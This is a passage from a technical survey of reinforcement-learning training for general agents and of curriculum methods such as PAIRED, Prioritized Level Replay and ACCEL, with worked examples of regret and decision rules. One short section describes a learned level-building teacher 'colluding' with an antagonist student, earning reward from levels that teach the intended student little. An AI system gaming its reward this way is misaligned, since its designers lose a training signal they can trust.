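The robot hand had one task at a time, under many physical conditions. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) varied the task as well, using DeepMind's simulated 3D world, XLand. Its games were built from simple relations such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold". A goal could be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to see an opponent whose own goal is to stay hidden. The layout of the world and the other players also varied. The agent received its goal as an input but did not observe its reward.

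After five generations of training, on about 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward in 95% of held-out tasks. The rest were impossible for people too, such as making an uncooperative opponent pick something up. This measure is lenient, since one successful time step out of 900 is enough. By a stricter measure, the agent earned at least 65% of the best possible return on a set of hand-made tasks. It also coped with a few situations that training could not produce. In one world with no ramp to the upper floor, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. This happened in a single observed episode, and the researchers say the throwing may just be what the agent does when it has no better strategy.

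*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next system, the Adaptive Agent (AdA). DeepMind added hidden rules to XLand for this system. For example, two objects might vanish when they touch, and a new one appear. AdA gets several attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and keeps its memory between them. This directly tests the third argument, because the agent has to discover the rules by experiment.

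AdA's score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, its median score rose with practice about as quickly as that of human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA's first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained to make only one attempt, so learning to adapt didn't hurt them.

The AdA paper also compares training on a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds × 50,000 games) with training on 25 billion (50,000 worlds × 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, and the benefit was greater for the larger of two networks. The paper interprets this as a sign that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. Even 200 million tasks could be too few because they recombine a limited number of worlds and games. Since the larger pool had more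 of both, the comparison can't show whether new worlds or new games mattered more.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach with far simpler ingredients in *Kinetix*. A Kinetix level is a 2D scene made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the scene, this can amount to walking, grasping, driving or playing pinball. The researchers trained agents for 5 billion steps on randomly generated scenes, then tested them on 74 hand-made levels not in the training data.

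Agents solved most of the small held-out levels without further training, and fewer of the medium ones. On the large levels, they improved slowly and unevenly, possibly because more of the large random scenes were impossible to solve and agents could learn nothing from them. The scenes are fully observable, so agents do not need memory to solve them. Their success on new levels is therefore evidence that variety can help even when agents do not learn during an episode.

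Varied training also gave agents a better starting point for learning new tasks. When Matthews and colleagues trained their general agent further on a single hard level, it learned much faster than an agent trained from scratch, and it solved some levels that agents trained from scratch never did. Stooke and colleagues found that about 30 minutes of extra training on a new XLand task could greatly improve their agent's performance, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

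### Worlds generated from a prompt

All of these earlier systems depended on a simulator that people had programmed. A newer approach is to learn the simulator from video. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that turns a text prompt into a 3D world that a user or agent can move through in real time. It generates 24 frames per second and keeps the world consistent for a few minutes. The prompt acts as a free parameter, so a designer can ask for an icy warehouse without having to program one.

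DeepMind has used these worlds with SIMA, its agent for following instructions in video games. In November 2025 it reported that a later version, SIMA 2, could improve by practising in newly generated Genie worlds. This shows that agents can learn in such worlds, but it is weaker evidence than the robot hand, because a skill learned there may depend on Genie's mistakes. A stronger test would be to try the skill in an environment that Genie did not generate.

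Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap ran a test of that kind in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). They trained a model of Minecraft on recorded play, then trained an agent inside the model. In the real game, the agent collected diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, in a small share of its attempts. This shows that skills can transfer out of a learned simulator, but the model imitates one existing game, so the experiment doesn't show that a wide range of generated worlds makes agents more general.

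### More levels or more kinds of task?

Adding more mazes to a set of mazes is different from adding a game about stacking blocks. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) argue that much of the research on learning to adapt had blurred this distinction. Researchers often treated running forwards and running backwards, or running on surfaces with different friction, as separate tasks. Mandi et al. call these variations of one task, and expected adapting to a new task to be harder.

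On CoinRun, they too found that training on more levels improved performance on new ones, and the benefit remained after further training. In RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, agents trained on 10 tasks, such as picking up a cup, and then had to learn an eleventh. Agents that simply trained on all 10 and then continued training on the new one did as well as or better than agents with specialised methods for learning to adapt, and much better than agents that started from scratch.

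The methods that relied on memory or a summary of recent experience instead of further training did badly. RL², which gives a recurrent network several attempts at each level, did not improve on new CoinRun levels. PEARL, which summarises recent experience as an extra input to the policy, failed on new RLBench tasks. Mandi and colleagues suspect that the RLBench tasks looked so different from each other that the agent could recognise each one by sight, so it never had to learn how to work out which task it faced.

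That would explain why AdA succeeded where these methods failed, since an agent can't recognise XLand's hidden rules on sight. The choice of network may also explain it. In AdA's experiments, a plain recurrent network adapted poorly, and adding attention, which gives the network access to specific earlier moments, recovered most of the difference. Either way, a wide range of tasks doesn't by itself teach an agent to adapt within an episode.

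The line between levels and kinds of task also depends on how the designer describes the environment. Every Kinetix scene has the same goal and physics, so formally they are all levels of one environment, even though driving a lorry and playing pinball are very different problems. Generality depends on how different the required behaviours are, which the number of levels does not measure.

### What variety costs

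Training in varied environments takes longer. Andrychowicz and colleagues' policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn a block in the basic simulator, and about 100 years to reach the same performance with every randomization. On their computers, this took 1.5 hours and 50 hours respectively. Akkaya and colleagues' Rubik's cube policy used about 13,000 simulated years. They found that policies learned much faster when the randomization ranges widened gradually than when they were wide from the start.

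Variety can also lower performance in familiar conditions, as it did for the small CoinRun network. When Akkaya and colleagues trained their cube-tracking network without randomization, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation but 129° on real images. Randomization raised the error in simulation to 6.5° but reduced the error on real images to 7.8°, a good trade for a system that will work in the real world.

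A related risk is overcaution. In the earlier floor example, a robot that can't test the surface does best to walk, which gives up 6 points whenever the floor is dry. The wider the range of training conditions, the more often a policy may have to trade speed for safety. Memory reduces the problem only when the agent can find out the conditions without losing much reward. In the robot-hand experiments, policies without memory often got stuck and ran out of time, which hints at overcaution, but the experiments didn't measure caution directly.

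Variety in training does not guarantee that a policy will work outside the training range Θ. The 2018 hand policy managed only a few rotations in a row with a sphere, perhaps because the team had not randomized anything related to rolling. When the team reran the block policy in 2019, on hardware that had since changed, its median fell from 13 rotations in a row to 2. However, the 2019 cube policy could still turn the cube several times in conditions outside its training range, with a rubber glove on the hand or some of the fingers tied together, although the team did not measure how much worse it got.

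Even a situation inside Θ may be too rare to learn from. AdA failed a task that people could solve, in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. The training generator could produce such situations, but almost never did.

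## How should the free parameters be set when nobody knows which settings matter?

If a designer knows how often each level will come up in use, the agent can train on levels in those proportions and aim for the highest average return. Dennis and colleagues accept that their methods may be unnecessary in such cases, for instance in a game where the designer can list every important situation. Choosing settings for the warehouse robot is harder because nobody knows how likely each arrangement of objects is.

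Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance, which means choosing between options without probabilities for the circumstances that determine each option's payoff. In reinforcement learning, the options are policies, the circumstances are levels and the payoffs are returns.

### Three decision rules

*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) traces three well-known rules for such decisions to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774, Abraham Wald in 1950 and Leonard Savage in 1951. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) studies such rules through the axioms they satisfy. Dennis and colleagues use Milnor's terms and match each rule to a way of choosing training levels.

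| Rule | The policy it picks | Matching way of choosing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's principle of insufficient reason | The one with the highest average return, counting every level as equally likely | Domain randomization with uniform sampling |
| Wald's maximin | The one whose worst return is highest | Worst-case training, where a teacher looks for levels on which the student's return is lowest |
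| Savage's minimax regret | The one whose largest regret is smallest | Regret-based training, where a teacher looks for levels on which the student's regret is highest |

Many papers call worst-case training "minimax", because the teacher minimises the return that the student tries to maximise. The name is easy to confuse with "minimax regret", a different rule.

Regret is the best return that any policy could achieve on a level, minus the return that the policy in question achieves there. If U(π, θ) is the return of policy π on level θ, then:

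Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

A return of 10 means a regret of 0 if the highest possible return on the level is 10, and a regret of 90 if it is 100.

### Where the rules disagree

Dennis and colleagues give two small examples. In both, a return of 75 or more is a success and a return of 0 or less is a failure. The first has two policies and two levels, and neither policy can succeed on level 2. Level 2 resembles a maze with no route to the goal, where trying to reach it slightly lowers the return.

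| | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Average return | Worst return | Regret on level 1 | Regret on level 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | 49.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Maximin picks policy A, which never succeeds, because its worst return is 0 and policy B's is −1. Policy A's return is 100 lower than policy B's on level 1 and only 1 higher on level 2. Minimax regret picks policy B, and so does maximizing the average return.

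The second example has five levels and six policies. Policy A earns 75 on every level. Policies B to F each earn 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four.

| | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Each of policies B to F | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Here the average picks one of the policies that sometimes fail, while maximin and minimax regret both pick policy A, which always succeeds.

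Changing how often each level comes up doesn't help. Exactly one of policies B to F fails on each level, so their five average returns add up to 400 under any fixed level distribution. At least one of them therefore averages 80 or more, while policy A always averages 75. A teacher that chooses levels based on the policy can avoid this problem, because it can give each policy the level on which that policy fails.

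### When minimax regret guarantees success

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper generalises the examples. It has three conditions:

1. Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every success is worth more than every failure.
2. The gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max, is larger than the spread among successes, S_max − S_min, and larger than the spread among failures, F_max − F_min.
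3. At least one policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. In the second example, the gap is 75, the successes span 25 points, and policy A meets the third condition.

The proof starts with the policy from condition 3, which succeeds on every solvable level, so its regret there is at most the spread among successes. On an impossible level, every policy fails, so this policy's regret is at most the spread among failures. Its largest regret is therefore smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap there, so it can't minimize the largest regret.

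The theorem's conditions are strict enough to exclude the maze experiments in the same paper. In the maze, a success earns between 0.1 and nearly 1, and a failure earns 0. Returns for successes therefore vary by almost 0.9, while the gap between the worst success and a failure is only 0.1. Suppose one policy solves every maze but wanders, and earns 0.4 on a short maze where 0.95 is possible. Another solves short mazes quickly but fails on long ones, where the best possible return is 0.3. The first has a regret of 0.55 and the second a regret of 0.3, so minimax regret would select the policy that fails on long mazes. A reward of 1 − 0.4 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) would meet the second condition, at least without discounting, because every success would earn at least 0.6.

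Choosing policies at random can also reduce the largest regret while still allowing failures. In the second example, an agent could pick one of policies B to F at random before each episode. Its expected return would be 80 on every level and its largest regret would be 20, below policy A's 25, but it would fail in one episode out of five. The theorem excludes this case only by requiring every achievable return to be a clear success or a clear failure. The third condition fails in the pair of identical-looking T-mazes from Beukman and colleagues, where no policy can reach the goal in both.

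One policy totally dominates another if its lowest return on any level is higher than the other's highest return on any level. Dennis and colleagues prove that, for deterministic policies in a finite environment, if a ranking places each policy above those it totally dominates and treats policies with the same guaranteed return as equal, then it ranks policies by their average return under some distribution over levels. That distribution may differ from policy to policy.

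### The answer depends on Θ

All three rules take Θ as given, and the way a designer draws it up can change which policy they pick.

Laplace's rule depends on how finely Θ divides the possibilities. In Gustafsson's example, one option yields 8 in one state of the world and 2 in another, while a second option yields 1 and 7. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4. Splitting the second state into two identical ones changes the values to 8, 2, 2 and 1, 7, 7. The second option now has the higher average, 5 against 4, although nothing about the world has changed.

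Random mazes have the same problem. A generator that draws the number of walls uniformly from 0 to 60 places 30 on average. One that flips a fair coin to decide whether each of the 167 tiles other than the start and goal is a wall places about 84. Both generators are uniform, the first over wall counts and the second over wall layouts, but they produce very different mazes for the agent to train on.

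Maximin and minimax regret don't have this problem, because a second copy of a level doesn't change the worst return or the largest regret. However, Gustafsson proves that no rule can be unaffected by duplicates and also meet four other plausible conditions. Minimax regret violates two of those four.

One condition is that adding an option should not change how the existing options rank. In the original example, the first option pays 8 and 2 in the two states and the second pays 1 and 7. Their largest regrets are 5 and 7, so minimax regret picks the first. Adding a third option that pays 0 and 12 changes the largest regrets to 10, 7 and 8, so minimax regret picks the second. In training, the options are the policies that the agents can learn, so the choice can depend on how good a policy is available for comparison. The other condition is that an option should rank above another if it is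 better in some states and no worse in any. Minimax regret can rank the two equally, which is one reason training on regret can stall.

Adding unusual levels to Θ also affects the rules differently. Suppose Θ includes one maze with no route to the goal. Every policy earns 0 there, the lowest possible return, so an excellent navigator and an agent that never moves score equally under maximin. Minimax regret isn't affected, because every policy has a regret of 0 on that maze. But a strange, solvable level can determine the largest regret, even if nothing like it will ever come up in use.

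### How PAIRED works

Minimax regret is hard to apply directly, because nobody knows the best possible return on a newly generated level. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second student, in a method called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). The protagonist is the student they want to train, and the antagonist is a second student that plays the same levels. The teacher, which the paper calls the adversary, is a third neural network that builds the levels. In the maze, training repeats these steps:

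1. The teacher builds the maze one object at a time. At each step, it observes the maze so far, the step number and a list of random numbers, which allows it to build a different maze each time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The maze experiments counted negative estimates as zero.
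4. The teacher and the antagonist get the regret as their reward, and the protagonist gets its negative. PPO then updates all three networks.

In the last step, the students can instead train on the ordinary maze reward while the teacher still trains on regret. Dennis and colleagues found that students learned to solve more complex mazes this way. They suspect regret is a noisy signal for a student because it varies with the other student's luck. However, their tests on new mazes used students trained on regret.

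The table shows what the teacher would earn for four mazes with a 250-step limit, without discounting and assuming each student gets the same result every time. For comparison, it also shows a worst-case teacher, which earns the negative of the protagonist's return.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | PAIRED teacher's reward | Worst-case teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
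| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both students arrive in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | −0.91 |
| Only the antagonist arrives, in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist arrives, in 150 steps | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

A worst-case teacher can maximize its reward by blocking the route to the goal, which teaches the student nothing. A PAIRED teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze, because the antagonist fails too, or for a maze that both students solve equally well.

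The PAIRED teacher does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, because the antagonist gets more reward for solving a maze faster. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the teacher has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues expect a curriculum to emerge this way, without anyone defining what makes a maze difficult.

The estimate is imperfect even when the two students are equally good, because it compares one student's best attempt with the other's average. If both solve a maze in half of their attempts and score 0.82 for each success, the estimated regret will usually be about 0.41.

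### What the theory guarantees

Under Theorem 2, the protagonist in PAIRED has a minimax regret policy, which minimises the largest regret, if two conditions hold. The first is that the three players have reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own strategy. The second is that the antagonist and the teacher are making a joint best response to the protagonist, which means that they couldn't do better even by changing their strategies together.

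The proof treats the antagonist and the teacher as one player because they earn the same reward. That leaves two players with exactly opposite rewards, so the conclusion follows from the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games.

A simple case shows why the joint best response matters. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* uses mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch a key first. Suppose neither student can use keys. The teacher gains nothing by building a maze that requires a key, because both students would fail, and the antagonist has no reason to learn to use keys while no maze requires one. Training can settle there because neither gains by changing alone, even though they could expose a large regret by changing together.

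Without assuming the joint best response, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. They also note that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium.

They tested whether coordination matters with two versions of PAIRED that had no fixed antagonist. Flexible PAIRED gave that role to whichever of two students was currently doing better, and the other version used populations of students and teachers. Both did worse than standard PAIRED, although they still beat domain randomization and worst-case training on difficult mazes. In a car-racing game, however, Azad and colleagues later found that flexible PAIRED did considerably better than the standard version. Keeping the antagonist fixed therefore does not always help in practice, even though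 the theorem relies on the teacher and antagonist coordinating.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls this partnership a form of collusion. The teacher should build levels that compare the two students fairly, but it has an incentive to help the antagonist succeed. This is harmless at the equilibrium in Theorem 2, where the antagonist plays as well as possible on the teacher's levels. Earlier in training, the teacher can earn a high reward from levels that suit the antagonist but teach the protagonist little.

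### PAIRED in mazes and on the hopper

Dennis and colleagues used five random seeds each to compare PAIRED with domain randomization and with worst-case training, which used the same kind of teacher but no antagonist. PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short routes and became more complex over time. Its students learned to solve mazes with longer routes than the other students could. Worst-case training did no better than domain randomization on this measure, even with several teachers and students.

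They then tested the students on human-designed mazes. Each trained policy made 10 attempts at each maze, which gives 50 attempts per method. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the two hardest mazes.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Worst-case training | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

All three methods did well on an empty grid and on one with 50 scattered walls, although worst-case training did significantly worse on the grid with walls. PAIRED outperformed the other two only on harder layouts, which random placement of walls almost never produces.

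The differences are large, but they come from five policies per method, and 10 attempts by one policy are not independent tests of the method. The team also chose settings for all the methods partly by testing them on a different labyrinth and a different maze, so this kind of layout was not entirely new to them. PAIRED's students still failed most of their attempts at both mazes, which people could presumably solve, so they fell far short of the theoretical ideal of succeeding on every solvable level.

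In the hopper experiment, the researchers at first limited the teacher's extra torques to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training. With a worst-case teacher at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. With PAIRED, the task stayed feasible because the teacher earned nothing unless the antagonist could cope with the same torques. The PAIRED policies also did better when the researchers varied the robot's mass and the friction of the floor.

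This shows that regret can replace a carefully chosen limit on the teacher's strength. The experiment put worst-case training at a disadvantage, since a careful engineer would have kept the torques lower. It also left out domain randomization, so it can't show whether PAIRED beats random forces.

### Why a learned teacher is hard to train

Other researchers found PAIRED hard to reproduce at smaller scales. Azad and colleagues report that the original maze results took 3 billion training steps, while they used between 250 and 500 million in their own comparison. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give several reasons why the teacher's learning problem is hard.

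The teacher makes dozens of decisions before it gets any reward. If a maze with 50 walls has high regret, the teacher has to work out from that single number which of its 52 placements helped. The students also keep changing, so a maze that earned a high reward earlier in training may earn nothing later. And the teacher can explore only a tiny fraction of the possible levels.

In response, the teacher often settles on a narrow set of designs. Mediratta and colleagues call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. In one of their experiments, the teacher could place up to 60 walls, but its mazes became emptier as training went on, and the students did badly on the test mazes.

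The protagonist can also fall behind the antagonist and never catch up. In the car-racing game, the teacher sets 12 points that determine the shape of a track, and the students drive round it using an overhead view. The teacher first found tracks on which the antagonist did much better than the protagonist. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became very simple, but the teacher kept earning reward for them because the antagonist still scored well and the protagonist didn't. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round these simple tracks, although the antagonist had learned to with the same algorithm and tracks.

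In this case, the expected curriculum fails. PAIRED favours the easiest level that separates the two students, which works only if the protagonist soon learns it. If the protagonist never does, the teacher has no incentive to move on to other levels.

### Stabilising PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading choices more widely, which they gave to the teacher and both students. The second is behavioural cloning, where the protagonist also learns to imitate the antagonist's actions. In a two-way version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

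They compared these with Robust PLR and ACCEL, two methods that search among random levels instead of learning to build them. The table gives the average success rate on 12 test mazes and the average score on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The comparison method is ACCEL in the second row and Robust PLR in the others.

| Training environment | PAIRED | With entropy bonus | With bonus and one-way imitation | With bonus and two-way imitation | Search method |
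|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with 25 walls | 24% | 45% | 59% | 39% | 64% |
| Mazes with 0 to 60 walls | 21% | 52% | 47% | 45% | 61% |
| Car racing | 26 | 498 | 386 | 641 | 531 |

The entropy bonus helped in all three environments. Imitation was less predictable. The best version differed in each environment, and in the mazes with 25 walls, imitation without the bonus scored only 18%, lower than plain PAIRED. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that imitation helps when the protagonist has fallen behind but can reduce robustness when it hasn't.

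With the right combination, a learned teacher beat the search method in car racing and came close to it in the mazes. But the researchers chose their settings using three of the 12 test mazes and three of the 20 test tracks. The plain PAIRED in the table also had no entropy bonus, although Dennis and colleagues had already given their teacher one in their own tests on new mazes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from restoring that bonus.

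Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned teacher with random editing of levels, but still used two students to estimate regret. In the mazes with up to 60 walls, this method did worse than PAIRED with an entropy bonus. On a two-legged walking robot, it beat plain PAIRED but not ACCEL. The estimate from two students may therefore be part of the problem, along with the difficulty of training the teacher.

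### Giving the teacher an easier task

CLUTR, a method from Azad and colleagues, reduces the teacher's task to one decision per level. It first generates random levels and uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each level into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the level from the list. This stage takes little compute because no agent has to play the levels. The researchers then freeze the network and train a PAIRED-style teacher to pick one list of numbers, which the network turns into a complete level. The regret the teacher receives therefore applies only to that choice.

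CLUTR's average score on the Formula 1 tracks was 10.6 times standard PAIRED's and 82% higher than flexible PAIRED's. The first figure is large partly because standard PAIRED scored very badly. On 16 test mazes, CLUTR's success rate was 45% higher than standard PAIRED's and 35% higher than flexible PAIRED's.

Two further experiments suggest why it works. Letting the autoencoder keep changing along with the teacher lowered the car-racing score by 29%. Training it on unsorted lists of track points, so that the same track could appear in many orders, lowered the score by 31%, even with ten times as much data. Both versions still scored more than seven times as high as standard PAIRED, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving the teacher a ready-made way to describe whole levels. However, CLUTR scored 14% lower than Robust PLR in car racing, and Azad and colleagues acknowledge that such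 teachers rarely produce levels structured like the ones people design.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) takes a different approach, called DEGen. Its teacher builds the maze while the student explores it, and generates only the parts that come into view. The algorithm can then match each part to the student's results in the steps that follow, so the teacher gets frequent feedback.

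DEGen has no antagonist to show whether a maze is solvable, so it estimates regret from the student's own experience and gives a score of zero to any maze the student has never solved. With a new estimate of regret, it matched or beat the search methods in small mazes and did much better in larger ones, where random generation rarely produces a maze that requires the key. The approach relies on the student seeing only part of the maze. It also lets the layout depend on where the student goes, so the teacher could in principle keep the goal away from whichever corridor the student tries first.

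### A teacher that observes the student's progress

In theory, a UED teacher takes the student's policy as an input. But PAIRED's teacher doesn't observe anything about the student, and can adapt only through its own training as its rewards change. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) introduces SHED, a method that gives the teacher information about the student's policy directly.

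SHED tests the student on a fixed set of 10 or 15 evaluation levels and gives the scores to the teacher. The teacher chooses a new training level, the student trains on it, and SHED repeats the tests. The teacher's reward is the total improvement in the scores, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. For example, gains of 0.2 on each of two levels and gains of 0.4 and 0 have the same total, but only the second pair incurs a penalty. SHED uses this direct measure of learning instead of regret, so it doesn't need an antagonist.

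The main drawback is that the teacher gets only one example to learn from each time a student finishes training on a level. To get more examples, SHED trains a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, to predict how a student's scores will change after training on a given level. The teacher then learns from both real and predicted results.

The experiments allowed only 50 training levels per student. After 50 rounds, each with a new student, SHED's students did better on unseen levels than students trained with PAIRED, ACCEL or domain randomization. This held for a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a maze, with five runs in each environment. Without the diffusion model, SHED only matched ACCEL on the lander and in the maze, so the predicted results seem to contribute to SHED's advantage.

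This evidence comes from very small training budgets, which put ACCEL at a disadvantage. Each student had 1,000 training updates, while the original ACCEL experiments used 30,000. SHED's teacher also needs about 2,500 levels of practice before it can train a new student well with 50 levels, so the method makes most sense for training many students.

SHED also had relatively few parameters to choose. The walker environment had eight, such as stump height and ground roughness. In the maze, the teacher chose only general features such as size and structure, and ChatGPT produced the layout. The paper warns that SHED may become less efficient when the teacher has many parameters to set, and that methods based on random levels may work better in that case.

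## How do replaying and editing random levels build a curriculum?

A teacher can generate levels at random, let the student try them, and return to the ones that seem most useful. This avoids the main difficulty with PAIRED because it doesn't require training a network to build levels.

### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, PLR. It works with any simulator that can recreate a level from an identifier such as a seed. Replaying a level means that the student plays it again with its current policy, not that it learns again from old data. Each episode has four steps:

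1. PLR decides whether to use a new random level or replay an earlier one. With a fixed training set, the probability of a replay is the share of the set that the student has already seen.
2. For a replay, PLR draws one of the earlier levels, favouring those with high scores and those the student hasn't played recently.
3. The student plays the level and learns from it.
4. PLR gives the level a new score and records when the student played it.

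Along with the policy, PPO trains a network to predict how much reward is still to come, and the score is the average size of that network's errors. Jiang and colleagues expected these errors to be largest on levels at the limit of the student's ability, because the outcome is harder to predict when the student solves a level only sometimes than when it always solves or always fails it.

Scores go out of date as the student improves, so PLR also gives some weight to staleness, the number of episodes since the student last played a level:

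P(level) = (1 − ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share

The score share is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. The staleness share is proportional to staleness. Researchers choose the constants ρ and β in advance.

Suppose the student has played four levels, the current episode is number 100, ρ is 0.3 and β is 1:

| Level | Score | Last played | Score share | Staleness share | Probability of replay |
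|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | Episode 98 | 48% | 2% | 34.2% |
| B | 0.25 | Episode 90 | 24% | 10% | 19.8% |
| C | 0.10 | Episode 60 | 16% | 40% | 23.2% |
| D | 0.02 | Episode 52 | 12% | 48% | 22.8% |

For level A, the calculation is 0.7 × 48% + 0.3 × 2% = 34.2%. Levels C and D are more likely to be replayed than B, despite their lower scores, because the student has gone longer without playing them. Only the order of the scores matters, so raising A's score to 40 wouldn't change any of these probabilities.

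Suppose PLR draws level A and the student's return is now close to its prediction, so A's score falls to 0.05 and A drops to third place. In the next episode, A's probability is 11% and B's is 37%. Over thousands of episodes, this moves training away from levels the student has mastered, without anyone having to label levels by difficulty.

The settings used on Procgen, β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, were more extreme. Level A would have a 90% chance in the first draw, because 1/rank is raised to the tenth power. Most of the variety in replays then comes from staleness. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that PLR improved results only when it used both scores and staleness.

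Agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with 10 runs per game. On new levels, PLR agents scored 28% higher on average than agents that drew their levels uniformly. The gain was statistically significant in 10 games, but its size varied. The score rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but only from 2.8 to 2.9 in Heist, close to what Keshari measured for random play. UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the training images, raised scores by 30% on its own and by 76% when combined with PLR.

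In MiniGrid tasks with known difficulty grades, PLR moved on to harder levels over time without access to the grades. In one of these tasks, PLR agents trained on 6,000 levels did better on new levels than agents trained on levels sampled uniformly from all roughly 4 billion. The PLR result comes from only three runs.

### Learning only from replayed levels

The original PLR trains the student on both new random levels and replayed ones. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proposed robust PLR, a variant that trains the student only on replayed levels. The student still plays new random levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. If a new level scores higher than the level in the fixed-size buffer that is least likely to be replayed, it replaces that level.

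This discards about half the data in their experiments. Discarding it can help because the two kinds of level reward different policies. Replaying high-regret levels favours policies with a low worst-case regret, while random levels favour policies with a high average return. The following example puts numbers into one from the paper's proof. There are two unusual levels and a great many ordinary ones:

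| | Return on unusual level 1 | Return on unusual level 2 | Return on each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Policy C | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Policy D | 0 | 52 | 26 |

The lowest possible worst-case regret is 50, which an agent achieves by picking policy A or B at random before each episode. Suppose half of training uses the two unusual levels equally, because regret is highest there, and the other half uses random levels, nearly all of them ordinary. Policies A and B earn an average reward of 50 in the first half and 0 in the second, or 25 overall. Policies C and D average 26 in both halves. The student therefore prefers a mix of C and D, which raises its regret on each unusual level to 74. If it learned only from the unusual levels, it would prefer A and B, which average 50 there, compared with 26 for C and D.

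The mix of C and D is still the better choice on ordinary levels, so discarding the random data makes sense only if the aim is to reduce worst-case regret.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if a share p of training comes from replays and returns span a range of width W, the student's largest regret at equilibrium is at most 2W(1 − p) above the lowest possible. With returns between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.2 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. If the student learns only from replays, the bound is zero, so the student has a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

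The guarantee assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, that the scores equal true regret, and that the teacher can choose any level in Θ. In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium, the scores are estimates, and the buffer contains only levels that the random generator produced.

Even so, robust PLR did well in the original experiments, which used 10 runs per method. After 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls, its average score on eight test mazes was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for PLR, 0.4 for domain randomization and 0.2 for PAIRED. Its advantage over PLR was statistically significant when both had made the same number of policy updates, which took robust PLR twice as many steps. In car racing, it beat PLR on the 20 Formula 1 tracks after the same number of steps, with half as many updates.

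The maze result depends on the generator. When it placed up to 50 walls, agents trained with domain randomization or any of the replay methods could solve almost every test maze after about 500 million steps. These random mazes were already complex enough that choosing among them made little difference.

### Editing levels with ACCEL

Random generation rarely produces complex levels, especially as Θ grows. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with ACCEL, which adds editing to robust PLR. After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it. The student plays the edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL adds it to the buffer if the level's score is high enough. In the maze experiments, ACCEL starts with empty rooms, and its edits add or remove walls or move the goal.

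The method assumes that small edits usually change regret only slightly, so that levels similar to a useful one are likely to be useful too. Here is how one maze might develop:

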